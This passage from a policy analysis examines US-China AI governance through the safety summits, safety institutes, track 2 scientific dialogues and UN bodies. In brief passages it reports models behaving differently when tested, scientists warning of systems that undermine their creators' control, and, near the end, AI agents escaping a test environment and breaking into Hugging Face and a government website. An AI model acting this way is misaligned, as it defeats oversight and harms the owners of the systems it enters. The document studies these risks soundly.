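The Bletchley summit also led to a regular scientific assessment of general-purpose AI, which has lasted better than the summits' agenda. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of modern AI, chairs it. Britain commissioned the assessment and provides its secretariat through the AI Security Institute, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

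Each participating government nominates one person to the advisory panel for the International AI Safety Report, as do the United Nations, the EU and the OECD. The panel comments on technical points in the drafts. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) states that the independent experts who write the report, more than 100 for that edition, have full discretion over its content. A government on the panel can therefore object to a finding but cannot block it, whereas governments approve the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's summary for policymakers line by line. Taking part in the AI panel does not commit a government to any policy.

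The United States and China both had representatives on the panel for the interim report of May 2024 and the first full edition of January 2025. The American representative came from the Department of Commerce. An update on safeguards in November 2025 still described a panel of 30 countries (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*). The second full edition, published in February 2026, lists 29, including China but not the United States (Bengio, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to have their country named in the final version. They have not explained whether they disliked the findings or were avoiding international commitments in general.

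The 2026 edition found that AI systems matched or exceeded experts on some tests relevant to biological weapons, and that some models behaved differently when they were being tested. Chinese and American officials can both cite these findings without relying on a source from the other country, which makes the report a modest example of the technical groundwork a broker can do. It resembles the early work of the Group of Scientific Experts on nuclear testing, except that the superpowers stayed in that group throughout. No American or Chinese rule is known to have come from the report.

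### The safety institutes

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit, and ministers told the UK Parliament that it was the first in the world. The United States announced its own at the summit. In Seoul, ten countries and the EU agreed to encourage cooperation between such bodies, and a formal network held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. The members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Australia had no institute when it joined and did not announce one until a year later.

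The members began with a problem that limits any international testing scheme. Two laboratories can test the same model and get different results because they phrase the questions differently or score the answers by different rules. In the first joint exercise, British, American and Singaporean testers examined one of Meta's openly available Llama models on general knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. Later exercises covered more languages, as well as AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The British and American institutes also jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release in late 2024. This gave Britain, a middle power, its own information about American frontier models, which Fey and Ramsay's work suggests a go-between needs.

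China had no institute to represent it when the network first met, but by the Paris summit it had announced the China AI Safety and Development Association. CSIS calls this an answer to demands for a Chinese safety institute, though it works differently from the British and American ones, linking existing universities and research centres. The network has not admitted the association, so the joint exercises cannot yet show whether Washington and Beijing would accept the same test result. The American institute's 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek found them less capable and less secure than American ones, which was unlikely to make Beijing more trusting.

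Governments renamed their AI safety institutes as political priorities changed. Days after the Paris summit, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In December the institutes' international network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The technical work continued under all three names, and perhaps survived in Washington because the new name made it easier to defend.

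### Whether either capital changed its policy

The American institute, CAISI, is the best candidate for an effect of the summits on policy. It did not exist before Bletchley, outlasted a change of president and still tests models. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that CAISI reached agreements in May 2026 to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It had made similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024.

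This is a change of policy and belongs on the third level. The fourth is doubtful, because the White House had obtained voluntary promises on safety testing from seven companies in July 2023, and Biden's order already required a federal standards agency to develop testing guidelines. Washington would probably have built some testing capacity without Sunak. The British example and the need for something to announce at the summit may have determined the new body's form and timing.

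The institute is also no longer central to American policy. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge, and that CAISI's parent agency has only a consultative role. It is unclear whether CAISI's tests will be part of the scheme.

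The main evidence that the summits influenced Beijing is the new Chinese association. China presented it around the time of a summit, and foreign institutes had been looking for a Chinese counterpart, so the summits plausibly encouraged its creation. But Beijing had introduced rules for generative AI in August 2023, before Bletchley, and was already developing its own safety standards. The association may have given foreigners someone to talk to without changing what Chinese developers had to do.

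The record is stronger for companies than for governments. Several large American developers wrote down what they would treat as an unacceptable risk because they had promised to do so by a certain date. California later required large frontier developers to publish such frameworks, which turned part of a voluntary practice into state law, though not federal law.

Critics of the later summits argue that the hosts gave up this agenda for investment and praise. In Paris, CSIS found lively discussion at side events about losing control of AI, while official documents and leaders' speeches played it down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity". A Carnegie Endowment article argues in the summits' defence that a broader agenda is a necessary part of building one that the rest of the world can join. It counts the safety institutes, and the fact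 that companies take testing seriously at all, as real but incomplete achievements.

This defence has some merit. Just before the New Delhi summit, ECFR wrote that most middle powers put innovation first and were uninterested in collaborating on AI governance. A host that insisted on talking only about catastrophic risk would have lost many of them, and might not have kept the United States either, given what Vance and Kratsios said.

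The institutes, the report and the company commitments all came from the first two summits, which were smaller and concentrated on safety. Paris and New Delhi drew far more signatures but produced nothing comparable on frontier risks. Wide participation may have required a broader text, but it was of little use in changing what Washington or Beijing did. President Emmanuel Macron seems to have drawn a similar conclusion, since he returned to independent testing and loss of control in a separate Paris declaration in November 2026.

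### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) names two priorities, prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI. The second brings back the word "safe", which India left out. Fabiola Gianotti, who led the European physics laboratory CERN for ten years, will help shape the programme. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

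NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) reports that Albert Rosti, a Swiss minister, said his country wants to establish "stable and effective processes" for international dialogue. This would address a weakness of the summits, which have no permanent secretariat to hold governments to their promises from the previous meeting. Without one, the ministers' work on severe risks was lost between Seoul and Paris. Switzerland is also better placed than Britain or France to offer good offices between Washington and Beijing, because it is not an American ally.

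Switzerland will have to compete for the attention of the United States and China. Tanner and colleagues report that in June 2026 the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in Washington favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Each superpower now has a forum where it can choose the guests and the agenda, so Switzerland will need to offer them something they cannot get there.

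## Unofficial scientific dialogues and Singapore as host

A group of Chinese and Western scientists agreed on a text about frontier AI before their governments did. They met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, and called for coordinated global action on AI safety on 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley Park summit opened. Scientists, former officials and some company researchers have since kept meeting in Beijing, Venice, Singapore, London and elsewhere. Most of these meetings are unofficial (track 2) talks, so they can change policy only if officials take up the ideas.

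### From a private meeting to a ministry

One well-documented case is the resumption of US-China military talks, which China cut off after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. Sarah Beran was the top China official on President Biden's National Security Council at the time. In NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), she recalls using track 2 meetings to float ideas about the level and topics of resumed talks. Officials then negotiated through formal channels, and Biden and Xi agreed at their 2023 summit in California to resume the talks.

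In that case a government supplied the ideas and tested them in private meetings. Scientists who want to influence AI policy, however, usually have to produce something useful themselves and hope that officials take it up.

A shared vocabulary is one such product. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so two negotiators could agree to a sentence about "AI safety" while one was thinking about software escaping its operators' control and the other was thinking about hackers. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) run a track 2 dialogue on AI and national security. Their teams published a joint glossary in August 2024, according to Brookings (2025).

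Experts can also draft proposals without either government having to put them forward. Participants share these drafts in briefings at home, and some dialogues present them to officials during the meeting.

Personal trust takes longer to build because the same people have to keep coming back. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology who attended several such meetings in the summer of 2026, told NPR that people speak more candidly when they don't need to reach a public consensus. Scott Kennedy of CSIS said the talks give each side "a sort of road map" of the other's views and likely reactions. A dialogue that publishes a joint statement is somewhat less candid but produces a text governments can quote.

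### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The best-known series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), publishes its texts. Four scientists convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and two Tsinghua professors, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, has hosted or co-hosted the later meetings.

At Ditchley Park, they and colleagues from Britain, Canada and elsewhere recommended "clear red lines" for AI systems. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it down at once, along with every copy. Developers would have to convince regulators, during training and before release, that their systems would not cross the lines. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* reproduces these passages.

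At the second meeting, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, the scientists proposed specific red lines. No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance", as quoted in Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. They also wanted to prohibit systems that seek power, deceive their creators, help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Besides Bengio, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, the signatories included Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI. On the second day the scientists presented the text to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

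The group turned to enforcement when it met in Venice from 5 to 8 September 2024. The Berggruen Institute, a think tank, helped to host, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, joined the scientists on the second day. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* proposed emergency agreements between states, safety assurances from developers, and more money for research on verification. It also called for an international body that could eventually enforce common standards. One method of enforcement would be to let companies into a market only if they complied.

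The Shanghai meeting of 22 to 25 July 2025 focused on deception by AI systems. In a joint statement, the scientists wrote that some systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control. They asked governments to require safety evaluations before and after release, and to agree on verifiable red lines. Hinton, Yao and Russell attended, and Wei Kai, who directs the AI institute of a Chinese government think tank, signed the statement. As in Beijing the year before, the group met senior Chinese officials and company executives.

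The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, with an Oxford University research group as co-host. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes its subject as societal-scale harm from attacks that use AI. The signatories predicted that criminals and other non-state actors with minimal resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. In the full text, also published by Tsinghua University, they gave the United States and China a particular responsibility for coordination and made these requests:

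- Each leading AI jurisdiction should build its own capacity to test models for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities.
- Governments and developers should agree on capability thresholds that trigger testing and delay a model's release, under "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone".
- Governments should share signs of AI-enabled cyberattacks across borders.
- Companies that make DNA to order should have to screen what their customers ask for.

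Many of the London requests avoid the assurance problem. If China screens DNA orders or secures its power grid, it is safer whether or not the United States does the same. The Beijing red lines would be riskier for both governments, because a country that stopped developing self-improving AI could fall behind one that secretly continued. The London requests are therefore easier to accept, but they would do less to slow a race.

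### Geneva and other track 2 talks

AI companies were already taking part in a separate channel before Ditchley Park. In July and October 2023, scientists and policy experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met representatives of Tsinghua and Chinese state institutions in Geneva. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*, which relays the Financial Times' report, says the organisers had first briefed American, British and Chinese officials, but does not say who paid for the meetings.

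The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation specialising in the Middle East and North Africa, convened the talks. Its founder, Salman Shaikh, said the main aim was to underscore the risks and opportunities the world shares as AI spreads, according to The Virginia Star's *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy* (2024). Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'* reports that ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part. The Western companies therefore talked to Chinese academics and state experts rather than to their Chinese competitors.

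Some of those competitors did work together in 2024 on security standards for large language models. Tencent, Baidu and Ant Group worked with Microsoft, Google and Meta through the Geneva-based World Digital Technology Academy, according to GZERO Media's *American and Chinese companies set new standards*. Companies have a commercial reason to do this, since common standards can make it easier to sell abroad.

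The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue is the longest-running of the talks devoted to AI. It began in October 2019, and the two sides had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). They have met in neutral countries, with funding from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation (Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*). Minderoo is the philanthropy of the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest and Nicola Forrest, so part of the funding was private Australian money.

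Two broader series also cover AI. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a US non-profit, and the China-U.S. Green Fund held the eighth round of a dialogue on the digital economy in Beijing in October 2025. Participants discussed semiconductors, among other subjects, and produced the *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2025). In December 2025 the Grandview Institute, a Chinese think tank, and Inter Mediate, a British mediation organisation, held talks in Beijing that covered AI's effect on nuclear security. CUSEF, a Hong Kong foundation started by the territory's former chief executive Tung Chee-hwa, supported the talks (CUSEF, 2025).

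The conveners of these talks included think tanks, mediation groups and a Chinese state university, but no middle-power government. Middle powers provided neutral venues, some of the funding and a few participants, which amounts to good offices at most.

### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025, while thousands of AI researchers were in the city for a large academic conference, Singapore's government brought together more than 100 people for an "International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety". They included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and academics from MIT, Stanford, Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Experts from the American and Chinese AI safety bodies also took part, although the international network of safety institutes had not admitted China.

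Singapore is unlikely to build frontier models, trades heavily with both powers and is affected by American chip-licensing rules. It therefore has the stake in a fair outcome that Kydd says a trusted go-between needs. Its officials had also worked with the scientists for some time. Kwok-Yan Lam, the head of Singapore's AI safety institute, signed the IDAIS statements in Beijing and Venice, and a senior official from its digital regulator also signed in Venice.

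The meeting produced Singapore Conference on AI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). This is a list of research that experts from many countries consider valuable, and it builds on the International AI Safety Report. It has three parts:

- **Assessment** covers ways to measure the risks of an AI system, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and methods for auditing developers.
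- **Development** covers ways to build a system that does what its designers intend, and to check that it does.
- **Control** covers ways to monitor a system after release and to intervene if it misbehaves, even if it resists.

The idea is that each stage should catch some of the failures that the earlier ones missed.

The participants looked for topics of mutual interest to rivals. Research qualifies if each side would benefit from the other having the results, and if sharing them would give away little competitive advantage. Some verification methods and risk management standards qualify. A technique that makes a model both safer and much more capable might not, because a government could fear helping its rival catch up.

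The follow-up has come largely through individual contributors. Bengio, Russell, Xue Lan of Tsinghua, Zhang Ya-Qin and the American physicist Max Tegmark all contributed to the Singapore Consensus and then signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai three months later. That statement repeated the call for research on verification and on systems that are safe by design. But the Consensus does not require anyone to fund the research it recommends. It is also much easier to agree that a question deserves study than to agree to limit what companies may build.

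### What rivals can share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines Singapore's question more systematically. It judges how far four kinds of research carry four dangers of joint work: advancing AI capabilities everywhere, helping the rival more than oneself, exposing secrets, and giving the rival an opening for sabotage.

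Bucknall and colleagues rate verification as well suited to cooperation between rivals. A method for proving how much computing power a training run used, for example, does not reveal how to train a better model. But inspectors inside a data centre could learn about its security, and a rival that helped design the method could hide a flaw in it and later fake compliance. The researchers suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. They also rate shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, as suitable because these mostly record what both sides already know.

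Joint infrastructure and joint evaluations are harder. A shared computing cluster could train dangerous models as well as safe ones. Testers often need special techniques to draw out a model's full abilities, and those techniques can also improve the model. For example, the instruction to "think step by step" began as a prompt that raised scores on many tasks. In the London statement, the scientists asked each leading jurisdiction to build its own testing capacity, which is consistent with this finding.

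The United States has shared safety technology with an enemy before. In the early 1960s it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Both countries gained from preventing an accident, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons.

In the second study, Siddiqui and colleagues looked for topics on which American and Chinese thinking already overlapped. In April 2024 they collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including government policies, company white papers and technical reports on models. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own public. They sorted 430 passages by the risk or form of regulation discussed. Two of the researchers then independently graded the overlap on each topic and settled disagreements by discussion.

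| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, academics and others |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; decisions nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; simulated attacks |
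| Weak | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data or computing power; legal liability; pilot schemes |

The strong overlaps mostly concern ordinary product quality and procedure. On dangerous capabilities, the two countries sometimes used similar words for different concerns. The concern in American documents was whether a model made it easier to build a chemical weapon than the internet already did. A Chinese government think tank also tested models on hazardous chemicals, but treated the subject as illegal content, in the same category as gambling and pornography.

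Siddiqui and colleagues recommended that the two governments discuss tests for capabilities relevant to national security and ways to keep advanced AI from non-state actors. They thought track 2 talks were better suited to newer ideas, such as registering models or using AI to automate safety tests.

The American half of the comparison is badly out of date because it relied heavily on Biden's executive order, which Trump revoked. The study also did not formally measure how consistently the researchers sorted the passages. A concern that appears in both countries' documents may still be one that neither government wants to discuss.

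Neither study is fully independent of the dialogues. Saad Siddiqui, a lead author of both, works for the Safe AI Forum, and Bengio co-wrote the first. That study lists no author from a Chinese institution, so its conclusions about what rivals could safely share come from only one side.

### Who takes part, and whom it serves

The signatory lists give some grounds for calling IDAIS unrepresentative. Nobody listed as an employee of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot signed any of the first four statements, though Anthropic's Sam Bowman signed two. Many of the other signatories are academics who were already worried about extreme risks, so their agreement is weak evidence that the wider industry in either country would agree.

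The IDAIS organisers have also had a better chance of being heard in Beijing than in Washington. IDAIS describes presentations to senior Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai, but no equivalent session with the US administration. Two of its five meetings were in China, two in England and one in Italy. Some track 2 participants told NPR that the Trump administration pays less attention to such talks than its predecessors did.

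A participant in the Geneva talks defended small groups, saying there was "no way to establish international standards" without agreement among those present, and that once they agreed, others would be easier to bring in. This argument is plausible for OpenAI and Anthropic, but less so for China, because several of the Chinese companies that would have to follow the standards were absent.

Other objections concern motive and secrecy. The Virginia Star called the Geneva talks covert in its headline, and Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that some people see any cooperation with a rival on AI as an unacceptable security risk. A government could also use friendly talks as cover, letting its scientists discuss restraint while its companies catch up, and American companies might attend to look responsible. The participants say that the White House and Chinese officials knew about the talks in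 advance. This answers the charge that they acted behind their governments' backs, but it does not show that either government was sincere.

The risk of leaks is easier to manage. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* identifies subjects that experts can discuss without revealing sensitive information, and warns that participants could accidentally disclose what their country's AI can do. Avoiding sensitive information limits what such talks can achieve, because the information most useful for reassuring a rival is often secret. Kennedy made a modest case for the talks, saying they can gain time and lay groundwork but can't fill a vacuum left by governments.

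### Traces in official policy

The strongest claim that unofficial dialogues influenced official policy concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use them. Brookings says its dialogue with Tsinghua had already identified this as an area of agreement. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who took part in track 2 talks on military AI, told NPR the agreement was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue". *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) also credits the Brookings talks with helping to prepare the official meeting in Geneva in May 2024.

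The order of events fits this account, and the principle is specific enough to recognise. But the United States had made the same commitment on its own in 2022, and by 2024 its officials were publicly urging China to follow. The dialogue may have helped persuade Beijing, or may only have shown Washington that Beijing was willing. Shanahan and Brookings are also describing their own work. Even if they are right, most of the credit belongs to an American think tank and a Chinese university, with a smaller share for the countries that hosted the talks and the Australian foundation that helped fund them.

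The wording on loss of control is harder to trace to the scientists. In 2026 Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for "early warning and emergency response systems", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). That September, as Beijing issued a new version of its AI safety framework, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman spoke of stopping AI from "getting out of control" (ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026)). These phrases resemble the IDAIS statements, especially the Venice proposal on emergencies. But in 2021, two years before the first dialogue, a Chinese government committee had written that AI must always remain under human control. The committee's chairman, Xue Lan, later signed three of the IDAIS statements, so some of the shared language may have come into the dialogues from Chinese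 policy. "Early warning" and "emergency response" are also standard terms in Chinese plans for floods and epidemics.

The timing also makes it less likely that the Beijing red lines were a source for Chinese rules on dangerous capabilities. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, a Chinese standards committee mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons in a text dated February 2024, a month before the scientists met. A later draft omitted the passage.

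There is better evidence that the dialogues influenced individuals and institutions. Zhipu's chief executive signed the red lines in March 2024, and two months later Zhipu was the Chinese company that joined the Seoul safety commitments. The Carnegie Endowment traces the China AI Safety and Development Association to a small group of scientists who became concerned in the late 2010s and developed their efforts partly through international discussions. IDAIS was one of several such forums, along with the Bletchley summit.

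Chinese leaders also have their own advisers. Zheng Nanning, the scientist who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned that July about losing control of self-improving AI, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*. He had signed none of the IDAIS statements.

The closest American match to the scientists' proposals is the warning channel that Washington proposed in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The scientists had called for incident reporting in their Venice statement and, in their London statement, for sharing information on cyberattacks across borders. But the resemblance alone does not show that American officials had read either statement, and they could have taken the idea from Cold War hotlines.

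Singapore reached a version of the first level of the scale because experts from US and Chinese safety bodies attended its conference. It probably made cooperation on verification easier to propose, but neither power is known to have changed a policy because of the Consensus.

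## The United Nations: paired resolutions, a scientific panel and a global dialogue

Singapore could choose whom to invite to its conference, but in the UN General Assembly each of the 193 member states has one vote. Smaller countries can therefore pass a resolution or create a new body even if the United States or China objects. They had a reason to do so for AI, because 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, had no part in seven major initiatives on AI governance, according to a UN advisory body's finding cited in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026). But the Assembly's resolutions are not legally binding, so a majority cannot force either power to comply.

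### Two resolutions in 2024

The Biden administration led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems. The US ambassador to the UN, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, had sought China's support since December 2023, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). The Assembly adopted the text without a vote on 21 March 2024. China was one of its 123 co-sponsors, as ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* reports.

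China then led a resolution on helping poorer countries build and use AI. The draft of 25 June, reproduced in the UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024), lists 27 co-sponsors besides China, including Indonesia, Egypt, Nigeria and Pakistan, but no Western country. By the time the Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 July, again by consensus, the United States had also become a co-sponsor.

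Each government gained something from the exchange and gave up very little. The United States got China's endorsement of its preferred vocabulary, while China got a text calling for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment for AI, which it could quote against American controls on chip exports. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called the two resolutions complementary, and a spokesman for the US mission said the Chinese one furthered the approach the United States had set out in March. Bloomberg's *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024) described it as the latest round in a "tug of war". Both descriptions seem right, since the two rivals can endorse each other's resolutions while competing for the goodwill of other countries.

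Third states improved the American text. Diplomats told Axios that the United States had accepted comments and changes from 120 countries. Developing countries added wording on the threat to jobs and on the electricity and broadband that people need before they can use AI. With so many governments invested in the text, China would have looked isolated if it had stayed out. However, Thomas-Greenfield dealt with the Chinese herself, and no third country is known to have carried proposals between Washington and Beijing. The two governments also had a working channel through formal talks on AI, which their officials held in Geneva in May, between the two votes.

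The paired resolutions reach the second level of the scale because the United States and China backed both. Neither country is known to have changed a domestic rule as a result.

### How Spain and Costa Rica built two new bodies

In September 2024 the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI recommended a scientific panel, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*. That month, governments committed in the Global Digital Compact to create one and to hold a regular dialogue on AI governance. Spain and Costa Rica were co-facilitators, responsible for consulting all member states and drafting a text they would accept. The General Assembly approved the text in August 2025 as resolution 79/325.

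The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms and publish an annual report on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. At the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss cooperation and compare what they are doing.

The main compromise was to give neither body any power over governments or companies. The Panel reviews existing research but does not carry out inspections, and its reports do not prescribe policy. The Dialogue can discuss rules but cannot impose them. Both deal only with non-military AI, while UN talks on autonomous weapons continue separately. UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, reported that the terms also split the Panel's two co-chair posts between a developed and a developing country, and the Dialogue's meetings between Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

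The co-facilitators, Spain and Costa Rica, were well placed to bring Europe and Latin America together. *Global cooperation on AI governance under way* (Singh, 2026) describes a computer analysis of the topics in national AI strategies. Spain's strategy had much in common with both the European and the Latin American groups, while the US and Chinese strategies did not cluster with any other country's. This may help explain why the co-facilitators could satisfy most of the membership but had less to offer the two countries that build frontier AI.

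The United States made its position clear a month after the resolution passed, at a Security Council debate on AI on 24 September 2025, the day before the Dialogue's ceremonial launch. South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, had organised the debate. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, said the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies "to assert centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The next speaker, China's vice foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu, said Beijing supported "the U.N. playing a central role in AI governance", according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*.

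NBC News also quotes Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, who answered that regulation would stay with sovereign governments and that the UN's new bodies would only provide platforms for cooperation.

### The vote on the Panel

On 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote on the Panel's 40 members. The General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, according to the UN's account of the meeting. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because it objected to a Russian member. Another 72 countries did not vote, so just over 60% of the UN's members voted for the appointments.

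AP (2026) reported that American allies voted with China and Russia. Australia, Canada, Norway and South Korea also joined a statement welcoming the Panel, which Cyprus read for the European Union. These governments were evidently willing to disagree with Washington in public when they had little to lose and many other countries were doing the same.

Lauren Lovelace, speaking for the United States, called the Panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence" and complained that the selection had not been transparent. She said her government would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies that may be influenced by authoritarian regimes". The Panel has no authority over AI, so the objection is wrong if taken literally. It makes more sense as a worry about what such bodies might become, which is how Kratsios later put it.

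The Panel includes two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, and two Chinese experts, Song Haitao and Wang Jian. Scientists from both countries are therefore working on a shared assessment that one of their governments voted against. UN Secretary-General António Guterres chose the list from more than 2,600 candidates after three UN bodies reviewed them. Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, leads the Panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

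The Panel's preliminary report came out in July 2026. According to Tanner and colleagues, it found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. Their decision protects the Panel's standing with Washington and Beijing, but leaves someone else to turn the findings into a proposal.

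### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. More than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

Neither superpower appears to have sent a minister. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, represented the United States and spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. China's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, Jia Guide, called the UN the "main channel" for AI governance. Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026) reports that he also defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose its AI products without being coerced into taking sides.

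The co-chairs wrote a summary of the meeting that listed areas where views were converging. Most of these areas concerned access to computing power and skills for developing countries, or the protection of human rights and children's safety. The summary is a modest outcome, given that the co-chairs had earlier said they wanted tangible ones.

The six months of consultations beforehand drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups, such as companies and researchers, put safety first. A forum in which governments hold the votes will therefore tend to spend more time on who gets AI than on what Washington and Beijing might do to make it safer. That suits China, whose main offer to the developing world is help with building AI.

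*The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) calls the Geneva session a "rare opportunity" at a time when other avenues for cooperation are closing. Some participants in a Brookings discussion later that month thought it had given governments in the Global South their first real chance to shape AI governance, while others found the talk abstract. Participants also pointed out that the Dialogue's mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Judged by the same standard as the other cases, the Geneva session reached the first level of the scale, though only barely on the American side.

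### The Security Council on 23 September 2026

Unlike the General Assembly, the Security Council can bind governments, but the United States and China each have a veto there. France held the Council's presidency in September 2026 and called a ministerial meeting on AI during the week world leaders were in New York. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France argued that AI made expertise in cyber, biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain, which would make it a matter of international security.

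Recent events had strengthened the French case. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the day of the meeting, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also got into an Australian government website.

Four outsiders briefed the Council: Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) sets out their requests. Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting incidents. Altman asked for common standards for measuring what models can do, and secure channels for warning governments about new threats. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a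 ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and developing ways to verify what frontier models can do.

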